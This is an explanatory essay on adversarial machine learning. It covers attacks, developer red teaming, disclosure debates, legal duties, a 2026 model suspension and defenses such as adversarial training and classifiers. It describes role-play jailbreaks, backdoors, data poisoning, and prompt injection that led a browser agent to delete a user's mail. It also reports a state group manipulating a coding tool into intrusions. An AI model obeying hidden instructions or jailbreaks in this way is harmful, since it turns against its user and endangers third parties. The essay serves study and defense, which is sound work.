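# Why machine-learning developers study attacks on their own systems, and whether publishing those attacks helps defenders or attackers

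## What is adversarial machine learning, and who takes part in it?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of deliberate attacks on machine-learning systems and of defenses against them. A machine-learning system learns its behavior from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. For a spam filter, the examples are many emails, each marked as spam or legitimate. A training procedure adjusts a set of numbers, called parameters, until the filter sorts most of these emails correctly. The trained filter is called a model. Because developers don't choose the parameters by hand, nobody can be sure how the model will classify an email unlike the examples, and an attacker can search for emails it misclassifies.

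*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), limits the field to attacks that exploit the statistical, data-based nature of machine learning. Breaking into a model's server by guessing the password is an ordinary computer crime, so it falls under general computer security instead.

Spammers and fraudsters attack machine-learning systems for money. Academics, government institutes and the companies that build the largest models study these attacks. The companies employ people to break their products, and often publish the methods. People disagree about whether publishing helps defenders or attackers more. The answer probably varies by attack, because attacks differ in whom they hurt and in what the attacker has to know.

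### The main attacks

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model makes a mistake. Researchers have put black and white stickers on road signs and made image classifiers misread them. In some demonstrations, the model classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign. Such mistakes put passengers and pedestrians at risk, most of whom neither built the model nor chose to use it.

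Data poisoning means planting material in the training data to change how the trained model behaves. According to Vassilev and colleagues, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail around 2016, hoping to corrupt its spam filter, which kept learning from new mail, so that later malicious messages would reach users. A poisoner can also try to plant a backdoor, which leaves the model's behavior normal until a particular word or image patch appears in the input. Because developers of language models collect text from all over the internet, a poisoner may be able to alter the training data without breaking into anything, by buying a lapsed web domain that a dataset still lists and changing what is on the page.

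In model extraction, an attacker queries a model to recover part or all of it, or to copy its behavior. A customer of a paid prediction service might submit thousands of inputs, record the answers and train a copy on them. The developer is harmed first, since the model was expensive to make. Others may be harmed later, because extraction is often a step toward another attack that is easier to plan with a copy.

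Training-data extraction targets the examples a model was trained on rather than the model itself. A language model can memorize passages from its training text, and a user who types the opening of such a passage sometimes gets the rest of it back. The output can include the email address or phone number of a real person, who may never have used the system.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained or configured it to refuse. In the best-known kind, role-play, the user asks the model to speak as a character without scruples and then asks that character the forbidden question. A universal jailbreak works across many kinds of request. The user is the attacker, and the victim, if there is one, is anyone harmed by what the user does with the answer. Jailbreaks also harm the developer, mostly by damaging its reputation.

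Prompt injection reverses that arrangement. The attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page, and the instructions make the model act against its user. Suppose an assistant with access to someone's mailbox opens a page to summarize it, and the page contains a line telling the assistant to forward the latest messages to a stranger. The user has done nothing wrong and may notice nothing. Vassilev and colleagues trace the weakness to a design feature of language models, which take in data and instructions through the same channel, and they compare it to a flaw that has troubled databases for decades. (They call this attack "indirect" prompt injection, and class jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks. Much of the literature uses "prompt injection" loosely for both.)

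### What the attacker knows

*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history and survey of the field, describes an attacker's knowledge by four components: the training data, the input features the model uses, the learning algorithm, and the trained parameters. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows all four. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. There is a wide gray area between the two. Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker is never wholly ignorant. Anyone who attacks a classifier of animal photographs, for example, knows that its inputs are pixels and that it was trained on photographs of animals.

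The parameters matter so much because an attacker who has them can calculate which changes will fool the classifier instead of guessing. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) states the task as an optimization problem, which is to find the smallest change *r* to an image *x* that makes a classifier *f* assign a wrong label *l*, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l*, while every pixel stays within its permitted range. An attacker with the parameters can compute how a slight change to each pixel would shift the classifier's output, then adjust all the pixels together in the most damaging direction. Random changes almost never produce such images. In the same paper, a classifier was still right about half the time when noise made handwritten digits hardly readable to people, but much fainter calculated changes reduced its accuracy to zero.

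Keeping the parameters secret helps the defender less than one would expect. An attacker can use the model's answers to estimate how to alter an input, and recent methods need relatively few queries, typically under a thousand in the work on classifiers that Vassilev and colleagues review. An attacker can also build the attack on a different model and then use it on the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this transfer on six small models trained to read digits. Images altered to defeat one network caused errors in a smaller one 20.3 percent of the time, though stronger random noise caused the smaller network no errors. Across all the pairs of models, the rate ranged from 2 to 87.1 percent.

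Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model. An attacker can use them to develop a jailbreak, then try it on a commercial model accessible only through its public interface. Vassilev and colleagues list this as a feasible way to attack closed systems.

A developer always has white-box access to its own model, so its staff can test against the worst case, an attacker who knows everything, including the defenses. An attack designed with knowledge of the particular defense it faces is called an adaptive attack. Outsiders usually know much less at the start, and publication is one way they catch up.

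### From spam filters to red teams

Biggio and Roli date adversarial machine learning to 2004, when Dalvi and coauthors, and shortly afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes to a spam email would get it past a simple statistical filter and leave it readable. They consider it a mistake to start, as many recent papers do, with the discovery that image-recognition networks could be fooled. Vassilev and colleagues find a precursor as early as 1988. Spammers were already misspelling the words that filters counted against them and adding harmless ones. In 2005 they began to put the text inside images. Filter makers responded with software that read text in images, and spammers then added random noise, which made the images look much like the distorted-letter puzzles that websites used to block automated programs. Biggio and Roli conclude that designers should simulate attacks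 before releasing a system rather than wait for others to attack it.

Academic work had grown well beyond spam by then. In 2006 Barreno and coauthors asked whether machine learning could be secure at all against an opponent who adapts, and sorted attacks by whether they happen during training or during use. The first known poisoning attack came the same year, against a system that learned to recognize computer worms.

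The papers of 2013 and 2014 drew a much larger audience to the subject because neural networks had just become very good at recognizing images. Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial example", altered photographs so slightly that a person could hardly see the difference. A leading network then classified every altered picture they displayed as an ostrich. Three of the seven authors listed Google as their affiliation, and another listed Facebook. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), all at Google, argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that networks make these errors because they behave too much like simple linear formulas. They also introduced a much faster way to produce adversarial examples and a way to train networks on them. Large developers were thus publishing attacks on their own kind of technology almost as soon as the subject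 became popular. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning posted online between 2021 and July 2024.

Most of the attention has since moved to language models, where the problems are less clearly defined. In the work on images, an attacker could change each pixel by at most a fixed amount, and an attack succeeded if the model gave a wrong label. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that a jailbreak has no such limit on its form, and that its success depends on whether an answer is "harmful", which has no formal definition. Developers also tend to patch commercial models after an attack is reported, often without announcing it. This is good for users, but it makes experiments harder to repeat. These difficulties make much of the evidence on whether publishing jailbreaks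 does good or harm less certain.

Large developers now have standing red teams, which attack the developers' own models to find weaknesses. Computer security took the term from American military exercises of the Cold War, in which, according to Google's report on red teaming, the red team stood for the Soviet Union and the blue team for the United States. When Google introduced its AI Red Team in 2023, it described hackers who play the part of hostile states, criminals, activists and disloyal employees. It said one of their main duties was to adapt attacks from research to work against real products, so the company's own defenders are among the readers of published attacks.

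Red teams vary in who carries out the attacks. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) examined six exercises, five run by Microsoft, OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic and one held at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some used hand-picked specialists in fields such as medicine or national security. Others used crowds of paid workers or conference visitors, and in some the developer used one language model to attack another. The crowds had limited time and kept returning to whatever was easiest to break, so harder attacks may have gone untested.

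### To study, to keep, to publish

A developer decides whether to look for an attack, whether to keep what it finds inside the company, and whether to publish it. Arguments about this research often treat these as one decision, but one doesn't settle the next. Anthropic released all 38,961 attacks from an early exercise on its Claude models so that others could test their own systems with them. When it later tested for national-security risks, it withheld the specifics as too sensitive. Someone could object to publishing those specifics without objecting to the tests. Feffer and colleagues found no common standard for deciding what to disclose, and the public had seen a concrete example of what went wrong in only three of the six cases they studied.

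Withholding an attack does not always keep it from becoming public. In 2013, a group that included Biggio independently developed much the same method for computing adversarial examples as Szegedy and colleagues. If either group had withheld its work, the other would still have published.

The common terms for how much the finder of an attack publishes, and when, come from software security. Under full disclosure, the finder publishes all the details at once, whether or not the developer has a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the developer first and publishes after a fix or an agreed delay, called an embargo. Under non-disclosure, the finder never publishes but may still warn the developer privately. Coordination may be needed even when the finder works for the developer, because attacks transfer between models and a competitor may have the same weakness without knowing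 it.

The terms assume that there is a definite flaw and that somebody can fix it, but neither is certain in machine learning. Musser, Lohn and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity*, report on a workshop of company security staff, academics, lawyers and government officials. They note that it is hard to distinguish an attack from ordinary behavior: a person who wears sunglasses past a face-recognition camera may be trying to evade it or may only be shielding their eyes from the sun. Repairing a model can require expensive retraining and make it somewhat worse for honest users, and sometimes no repair is feasible, so an embargo that lasts until there is a fix could last forever.

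### The model as target and as tool

Attacking a model is different from using one to cause harm. Someone who puts stickers on a stop sign to make a model misread it is attacking the model rather than using its abilities. A swindler who asks a chatbot for a polite business letter and sends it to a thousand pensioners is using the model as a tool, not attacking it, because the chatbot did what its maker intended.

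In a jailbreak, the user attacks a model's restrictions in order to use its abilities against somebody else. Older classifications grouped attacks by whether the attacker wanted to stop a system from working, make it give wrong results, or learn its secrets. Jailbreaks had no obvious place among these, because the jailbreaker wants the system to work well. Vassilev and colleagues therefore add another objective, misuse enablement, for systems that generate text or images.

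The difference is clear when the attacker can alter the model itself, as anyone can with an open-weight model. Rando and colleagues remark that this would be pointless with an image classifier, because the attacker would only ruin its accuracy. With a language model, attackers can retrain their copy until it no longer refuses harmful requests, and they need not care if this damages its other abilities as long as it still provides the harmful information.

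Prompt injection can also turn a model against its user. This can happen when the model is an agent, a system that takes actions such as running commands or sending mail, and it follows hidden instructions.

The danger of publishing a jailbreak depends partly on what the model can do once its restrictions are gone, and on whether the user could have got the same help elsewhere. A jailbreak for a model that can't provide dangerous help does little beyond embarrassing its developer, but the publication becomes more dangerous if the same wording still works on a more capable successor.

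## What do developers gain from attacking their own models?

A company that attacks its own model pays for skilled staff and computing time, and the repairs often make the product refuse more harmless requests. The benefit to the company depends on whom the attack would have harmed. Model theft hurts the developer, and prompt injection hurts its customers, who can cancel. A jailbreak mostly hurts people who are neither, so the developer's reasons to look for one depend much more on ethics, the law and the risk of scandal.

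### Selling agents

Developers hope to sell agents that read mail, operate a browser and make purchases. These tasks expose the agent to text written by strangers. A customer who has to watch the agent constantly has little reason to pay for it. In the prospectus for its planned stock-market listing, Anthropic warned investors that agents could delete data or complete financial transactions before anyone could step in, according to NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*.

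In August 2025, Anthropic announced a trial of an agent that works inside the customer's web browser. The announcement, *Piloting Claude for Chrome*, describes how Anthropic's staff attacked the agent with hidden instructions. The attacks succeeded 23.6 percent of the time before the company added new defenses and 11.2 percent afterwards. In one test, an email contained instructions to delete messages for security reasons, and the agent deleted the user's mail without asking. Few people would give an assistant access to their inbox if one in nine attacks on it succeeded, and Anthropic opened the trial to only 1,000 customers. The developer and the customer have nearly the same interest here, because a developer that skips the tests will probably lose the sale.

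### Protecting the model and its training data

A developer has an even more direct interest in preventing theft. One way to steal a model is to train a new model on its answers. This is called distillation, and developers also do it with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. In *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) asked people who work with machine learning why they considered particular attacks relevant. For model theft, respondents mostly gave business reasons, including lost intellectual property, competitors who would get the same results with little effort, and the money already spent on training.

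In a 2026 misuse report, Anthropic described "an industrial-scale, covert campaign to extract a model's capabilities" and build them into another model, according to the Florida radio station WDBO. It was the only case in the report to involve the company's newest and most capable models. Each request in such a campaign can look like ordinary paid use, but a developer that has copied its own model can estimate how many answers a copyist needs and look for customers who ask for that many. Outside researchers have also recovered part of a commercial model's parameters through its public interface, which is a separate danger from distillation, where a new model is trained on an existing model's answers.

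When a model leaks its training data, the developer may face complaints, fines and lost contracts. Grosse and colleagues surveyed people about membership inference, an attack that reveals whether a particular record was in the training data. Respondents' reason for concern was, by far most often, the resulting data breach. A few named European privacy law.

Google tested for such leaks in VaultGemma, a small language model it released in September 2025. The company trained the model with differential privacy, which adds random noise during training so that no single example can affect the result by more than a set amount. Google's researchers tried to get the model to complete passages from its training data and detected no memorization. But the protection reduced the model's performance, which by Google's own comparison was about that of ordinary models from five years earlier. Most customers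 would not accept that, so developers of leading models have to rely on weaker protections and on testing for leaks.

### Preventing catastrophic misuse

Developers also say they want to keep their models from helping anyone do harm on a very large scale. Anthropic's prospectus cites a September 2025 incident in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, the company's programming tool, and tried to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. A few of the intrusions succeeded, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, and the victims were not the people who had bought access to the tool.

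Outsiders can't tell how much of this work comes from concern for the victims. A model that helped someone shut down a power grid would badly harm the public and quite possibly ruin its developer, so both selfish and conscientious companies would want to prevent it. They would differ over smaller harms, such as a fraud that costs strangers a few thousand dollars each and never makes the news.

### Legal duties

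The European Union requires some developers to attack their own models. Under Article 55 of the EU AI Act, developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. A model is presumed to have systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but developers who had a model on the market before then have until August 2, 2027, to comply. The European Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2, 2026.

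Article 15 covers a different group, the providers of high-risk systems, such as those that sort job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Providers must make these systems accurate, robust and secure enough for their purpose and, where appropriate, guard against threats including data poisoning, adversarial examples and attacks on confidentiality. These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), reports that an amending law has delayed the high-risk rules until December 2, 2027, for uses that the Act itself lists, such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028, for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

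Article 15 requires a provider to reach a certain level of security, so the provider will test as much as it thinks it needs to. Article 55 requires the developer to test and keep a record even if it would rather not know the result.

A United States executive order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary scheme in which developers may give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the Commerce Department showed that it could also act without a developer's consent.

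### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which it considers better at finding and exploiting software flaws than all but the most skilled human experts, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, to the public. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on these safeguards in the month before the launch. The safeguards relied heavily on classifiers, smaller AI systems that read requests and answers and block whatever looks like help with an attack. Anthropic set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that a user who got slightly past them would still be some distance from anything dangerous.

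Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that its own staff, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and several private organizations spent thousands of hours attacking the model's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. Anthropic had warned at launch that someone would probably find one eventually, and that narrower jailbreaks were to be expected.

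On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordering it not to give foreign nationals access to either model without a license. The order applied inside and outside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, puts the time allowed for compliance at roughly 90 minutes. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in that time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

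Lutnick wrote that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could get hold of the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), which draws on a copy of his letter. Anthropic said he gave no details of the concern. The company understood that officials believed they had learned of a jailbreak, for which they had offered only verbal evidence. It later traced the matter to a report by Amazon researchers, whose prompts had led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic described the method as essentially asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

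Anthropic and the government disagreed about how much this mattered. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, and several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the Amazon researchers had bypassed the classifiers only for requests that were probably harmless, and had not obtained anything that only Mythos could produce. Anthropic had an interest in that conclusion, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to the other models could repeat the test, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

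The government has described its reasons only in general terms. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model", according to S&P Global (2026). He said it was not based on a phone call, and would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House. He also said that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not have to. Amazon sells models that compete with Anthropic's, and an analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) thought it had little to lose if the leader in the field stumbled. Amazon's interest is a reason to check its claims carefully, but it doesn't make them false.

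On June 26 Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organizations and to its own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). He withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless programming requests than before, and the company sent all blocked requests to an older model. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. Those commitments included a promise to tell the government about malicious activity, according to iTnews' *US removes curbs on Anthropic's latest Fable and Mythos AI models*.

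Anthropic thus lost its newest product for 18 days while it was preparing to sell shares. The company now lists the episode as a business risk in its prospectus and warns that similar actions could significantly harm its reputation, according to Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). The White House also asked OpenAI to restrict its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of approved partners, according to Gold's *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (2026).

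If Anthropic's red team had found the technique before June 9, the company could have blocked it before the launch or explained to officials in advance why it considered the technique harmless. The repair took less than three weeks, even under pressure. The case therefore gives developers a strong commercial reason to search harder for flaws. However, if Anthropic is right about the flaw, the penalty had little to do with how dangerous it was. A developer might also conclude that the report caused the losses, and that it would be better off if outsiders found it harder to make one.

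### Why a developer might do too little

When a transaction imposes a cost on people outside it, economists call that cost an externality. Companies tend to spend too little on preventing these costs, because they pay for the prevention and others get most of the benefit.

In a hypothetical case, a red-teaming project would cost a developer $4 million and would certainly find and fix one jailbreak. If nobody fixes the jailbreak, scammers can be expected to use it to take $10 million from people who have never dealt with the company, and the developer can expect to lose $1 million through emergency repairs and departing customers. The project would be worthwhile for society as a whole because it would prevent $11 million in losses for $4 million. But the developer would save only $1 million of its own money, so it would turn the project down.

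Liability could change the developer's decision. If courts made it pay 30 percent of the strangers' losses, its own expected loss would rise from $1 million to $4 million, and it would break even on the project. With any larger share it would go ahead. The share may be small, since people who lose money to a swindler will rarely find out which model wrote the letter, let alone which jailbreak the swindler used. But the expected share isn't zero, since Anthropic tells investors that people could sue it over harm caused by its models, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

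The threat of a suspension also changes the calculation, though less usefully. Suppose the unfixed jailbreak brings a 10 percent chance of a suspension that would cost the same invented developer $40 million. That adds $4 million to its expected loss, which makes the project worthwhile. But the developer would have the same reason to fix a harmless jailbreak that alarmed officials. It would look first for the weaknesses that officials were likely to hear about, which may not be the ones that harm strangers the most.

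A serious incident at one developer can also harm its competitors. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, from Boston 25 News, reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that such an incident at any leading AI company could damage the whole industry's reputation and bring sweeping regulation. Each developer therefore benefits from the others' testing without paying for it, and can hope they will do more.

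The law can even give a developer a reason not to learn about a flaw. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite legal scholars who have warned since 2024 that a developer may avoid documenting its models' risks because the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence. Without a record, the company can claim ignorance. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 for a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm, then retreated from that position after public criticism. The testimony shows that OpenAI cared about liability, but not that it ignored any flaw because of it.

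Their most striking evidence comes from Barton-Cooper's experience. In October 2025 he reported a universal jailbreak to xAI, the maker of the Grok models, at the company's email address for such reports. He attached partly redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Fear of creating a record of the problem would explain the silence, but so would a small safety team with too many reports to answer. Both writers also have a stake in the issue. Gleave runs FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests models for developers before release, and Barton-Cooper looks for jailbreaks himself.

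Keeping a written record of flaws is less of a legal risk than it first seems, because a detailed warning that a company ignored is better evidence of negligence than a record of a flaw and its prompt repair. The risk is greatest for a company that records a flaw and then can't fix it, as sometimes happens in machine learning, or decides that the repair would cost too much. For the largest models sold in Europe, Article 55 requires companies to keep a record, but it doesn't determine how candid that record will be.

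Developers also like to announce that their models have withstood outside attack, so a confirmed universal jailbreak is embarrassing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that this tempts companies to play down what outsiders report, especially as the companies usually rate the severity themselves and bind bug-bounty participants to secrecy. Not every company does this. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes a failure that Anthropic disclosed itself. Anthropic said it did so partly to prompt other developers to check for similar failures. The disclosure gave those developers useful information, though it also led to a bad headline for Anthropic.

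Neglecting jailbreaks also used to do little harm. In *Jailbreaking*, a post for the security firm Blue41, Van hamme wrote that companies did not care about jailbreaks and that he partly agreed with them. Users could then get little from a jailbroken model that they could not find with a search engine or in a textbook. Anyone determined to do harm could download an open-weight model with its refusals already removed. He expected jailbreaks to become more harmful as models became more capable, and for hacking, at least, they have. A company that formed its habits in those years may still be spending as though a jailbreak were only an embarrassment.

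### What practitioners report

Surveys suggest that few companies that use machine learning could do this testing themselves. In *Adversarial Machine Learning - Industry Perspectives* (2020), Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, all from Microsoft, interviewed 28 organizations, 18 of which had more than 1,000 employees. At each one, they spoke with the developer in charge of the models and the person responsible for security, who were sometimes the same person. Most of the organizations worked in security-sensitive fields such as cybersecurity, health care, government and banking. None were startups, and most were based in the United States or Europe.

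Even so, only five of the 28 organizations said they had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Only six, all large companies or government bodies, were ready to assign staff to it. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to protect their systems. (The paper's introduction gives 25 of 28.) One security analyst said his organization worried mainly about phishing and malware, and that attacks on machine learning looked "futuristic".

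Ten respondents said data poisoning was the attack that would hurt them most, and six chose model theft. Only two chose adversarial examples, which had dominated academic research for years. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the votes for poisoning were partly due to the fame of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. Within a day, users had taught it to post abuse. Respondents seem to have feared the attack they had heard of and could connect with their own business. Few of them had products such as cars or drones, where a misread road sign could kill someone.

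Many of the people interviewed assumed that somebody else had already done the work. Security staff expected the standard software for building models to be safe from attack because large companies had published it. The ten of 28 organizations that rented models as an online service expected the provider to make them robust. Because its customers rely on it in this way, a large developer has another commercial reason to attack its own models. But customers who don't know how to test a model can't tell a careful provider from one that has hardly tried, so the careful provider may struggle to charge more.

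Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners with an anonymous, unpaid questionnaire. The respondents came from at least 26 countries and many fields, the largest being health care and IT security, and more than a fifth worked for organizations with fewer than 50 people. The researchers recruited through their own contacts and through online communities, including one for a tool that tests models against attack, so respondents may be more interested in the subject than practitioners in general.

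Twenty-four of the 139 respondents said that somebody had circumvented one of their AI systems, but when asked what had happened, only five described an attack on machine learning itself. Two of those five described self-driving vehicles that had misread images, and they doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. In the clearest case, workers hired to label training data stalled or sabotaged the labeling because they feared that automation would take their jobs.

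In the survey, organizations that had suffered an incident or expected one had more protective measures, as did those that had used machine learning for longer. The number of employees made no measurable difference. The survey can't show whether the measures came before or after the incidents, but the pattern fits organizations that start defending themselves after an incident harms them. If so, they would do little about a weakness that harms only outsiders.

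In the most recent and smallest of the three studies, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia*, Kakkad, Chung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 professionals recruited at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity and through a university's alumni network. Those with training or work experience in security were more worried about attacks on machine learning, but a background in machine learning made no significant difference. Five of the 12 had encountered security vulnerabilities in machine-learning projects. The researchers also gave 15 students two hacking exercises, including one in which the students corrupted a bakery chatbot through the messages they sent it. Afterwards, more of the students saw a connection between machine learning and security. As Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge, with so few participants the results are only suggestions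 for further research.

None of these studies covers the few companies that build the largest models. The surveys mainly describe companies that buy or adapt other people's technology, and only two of the 28 organizations in the 2020 study built their systems from scratch. The first two surveys also predate the rapid spread of chatbots from late 2022, so today's customers may know more. The surveys' main use in explaining why large developers test is the information they give about customers.

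### When an attack protects someone

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Kendra Albert, Jonathon Penney, Bruce Schneier and Ram Shankar Siva Kumar argue that people can use attacks on machine-learning systems for socially desirable ends, and that defenses against those attacks can help suppress dissent or stop outsiders from investigating a system. They dispute the view, common to most research on these attacks, that the attacker is the wrongdoer and the system's owner is the victim.

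Suppose a government films a demonstration and runs the footage through face recognition. A protester who wears makeup that defeats the software is using the same kind of attack as a burglar who wears it to get past a camera. If the supplier then trains its model to recognize faces despite the makeup, the product is more secure by any technical measure, but the protester may go to prison. Artists protect themselves similarly with Glaze, a tool that slightly alters their pictures to make their style harder for image generators to imitate.

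Attacks that extract information can also either harm or help the people whose data a model was trained on. A stranger who uses membership inference to find out that a hospital's records include a patient threatens her privacy. But if a company has trained a model on her medical photographs without permission, the same attack may be her only way to prove it. A defense that makes the model's answers reveal less will protect her from the stranger, but it will also make the company's misuse harder for her to prove.

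Developers also have legal means of preventing others from investigating their models. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that probing a model for harmful answers breaks the developers' usage policies, and that promises not to prosecute good-faith security research may not cover jailbreaks. A rule against attacking the model thus applies to academics checking the developer's safety claims as well as to criminals.

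This doesn't make attacks good in general, since the burglar can buy the same makeup as the protester. But it complicates the idea that developers simply spend too little on security. In the invented example, strangers would have been better off if the developer had spent more, whereas the people in the government's pictures would be better off if the supplier spent less. The supplier has no commercial reason to consider them, because its customer is the government. Albert and her coauthors look for remedies in efforts to make sellers of commercial spyware respect human rights, which focus on who may buy the product and what they may do with it.

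## How does knowledge of an attack become a defense?

A developer who learns of an attack on a neural network can train the model to withstand it, train a second model to detect it, or change the system around the model so that a successful attack does less damage. The developer can't find and rewrite the faulty lines, as a programmer usually can in ordinary software, because the network's behavior comes from parameters that training adjusts all together. After building a defense, the developer has to find out whether it works, and the field has a poor record of doing so.

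### Training the model on attacks

In adversarial training, the developer attacks the model throughout its training and teaches it to give the right answer anyway. Goodfellow and his coauthors tried this in 2014 with their fast method of producing adversarial examples. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put the attack and the defense into one formula:

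min over *θ* of E [ max over *δ* in *S* of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *δ*, *y*) ]

Here *x* is an input such as a photograph, *y* is its correct label, and *θ* is the model's parameters. The loss, *L*, is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. *S* is the set of changes the attacker may make, for example all changes that alter no pixel by more than a fixed amount, and *δ* is the one the attacker picks. E is the average over all the inputs the model might receive, with their labels. In the inner part of the formula, the attacker picks the change that makes the loss as large as possible, and in the outer part, the developer picks the parameters that make the average of these worst losses as small as possible.

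An invented image has only two pixels, with brightness 0.5 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, and its correct label is "cat". The model multiplies the first pixel by 2 and the second by −1, adds the results, and answers "cat" if the total is above zero. The total is 0.6, so the model is right. An attacker can change each pixel by up to 0.3. Darkening the first pixel and brightening the second both lower the total, so the attacker changes them to 0.2 and 0.7. The total falls to −0.3 and the model gets the image wrong. The loss, measured by the common formula ln(1 + e^(−total)), rises from 0.44 to 0.85.

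The developer now adjusts the two parameters, 2 and −1, to reduce the loss on the altered image. For this measure of loss, a training step of size 1 adds to each parameter the brightness of its pixel times 1/(1 + e^total), which is about 0.574 when the total is −0.3. The parameters become 2 + 0.574 × 0.2 = 2.115 and −1 + 0.574 × 0.7 = −0.598. The altered image now gives a total of about 0.004, just enough for the model to output "cat". No permitted change to the image would give a lower total, so the model now classifies every permitted version of it correctly. Training repeats the attack and the adjustment many times on many images.

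In this example, a single calculation finds the worst change because the total is a simple sum. A neural network responds in a more complicated way, so one large step can miss the worst change. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps, recalculates the most damaging direction after each one, and brings any pixel that has changed too much back within the limit. They took 40 steps for handwritten digits. When they trained networks on one-step attacks that allowed large changes, the networks learned to handle those alterations but had no resistance to the multi-step attack.

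An ordinary network classified 99.2 percent of the digits correctly, but only 6.4 percent after a one-step attack. With adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues got 98.8 percent on unaltered digits and 89.3 percent against the strongest attack they tried. The method worked much less well on small color photographs. The adversarially trained network correctly classified only 45.8 percent of attacked photographs, and its accuracy on unaltered ones was 87.3 percent, compared with 95.2 percent for a network with ordinary training. The method also needs larger networks. Very small networks trained this way assigned every image the same label.

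The protection covers only the changes in *S*. The digit network had learned to withstand changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, and its accuracy dropped sharply soon after the attack exceeded that limit. A sticker on a stop sign would exceed such a limit because it changes a few pixels completely. Jailbreaks have no such limit, so developers train language models on examples of known attacks and hope that the models resist new ones too.

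### Training a second model to catch attacks

A developer can also leave the model as it is and put classifiers around it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic did this for its Claude models. The researchers wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, about what the model may and may not discuss. For instance, the model could explain the properties of household chemicals, but not how to purify restricted ones. A language model without refusal training then wrote many questions and answers, both permitted and forbidden.

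The researchers then used attacks that other people had published to create training data for the defense. They disguised the questions and answers by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying existing jailbreak techniques. They also gave a language model descriptions of known techniques and had it write new attacks. They used this data to train one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's answer as it appeared, which could cut the answer off partway through.

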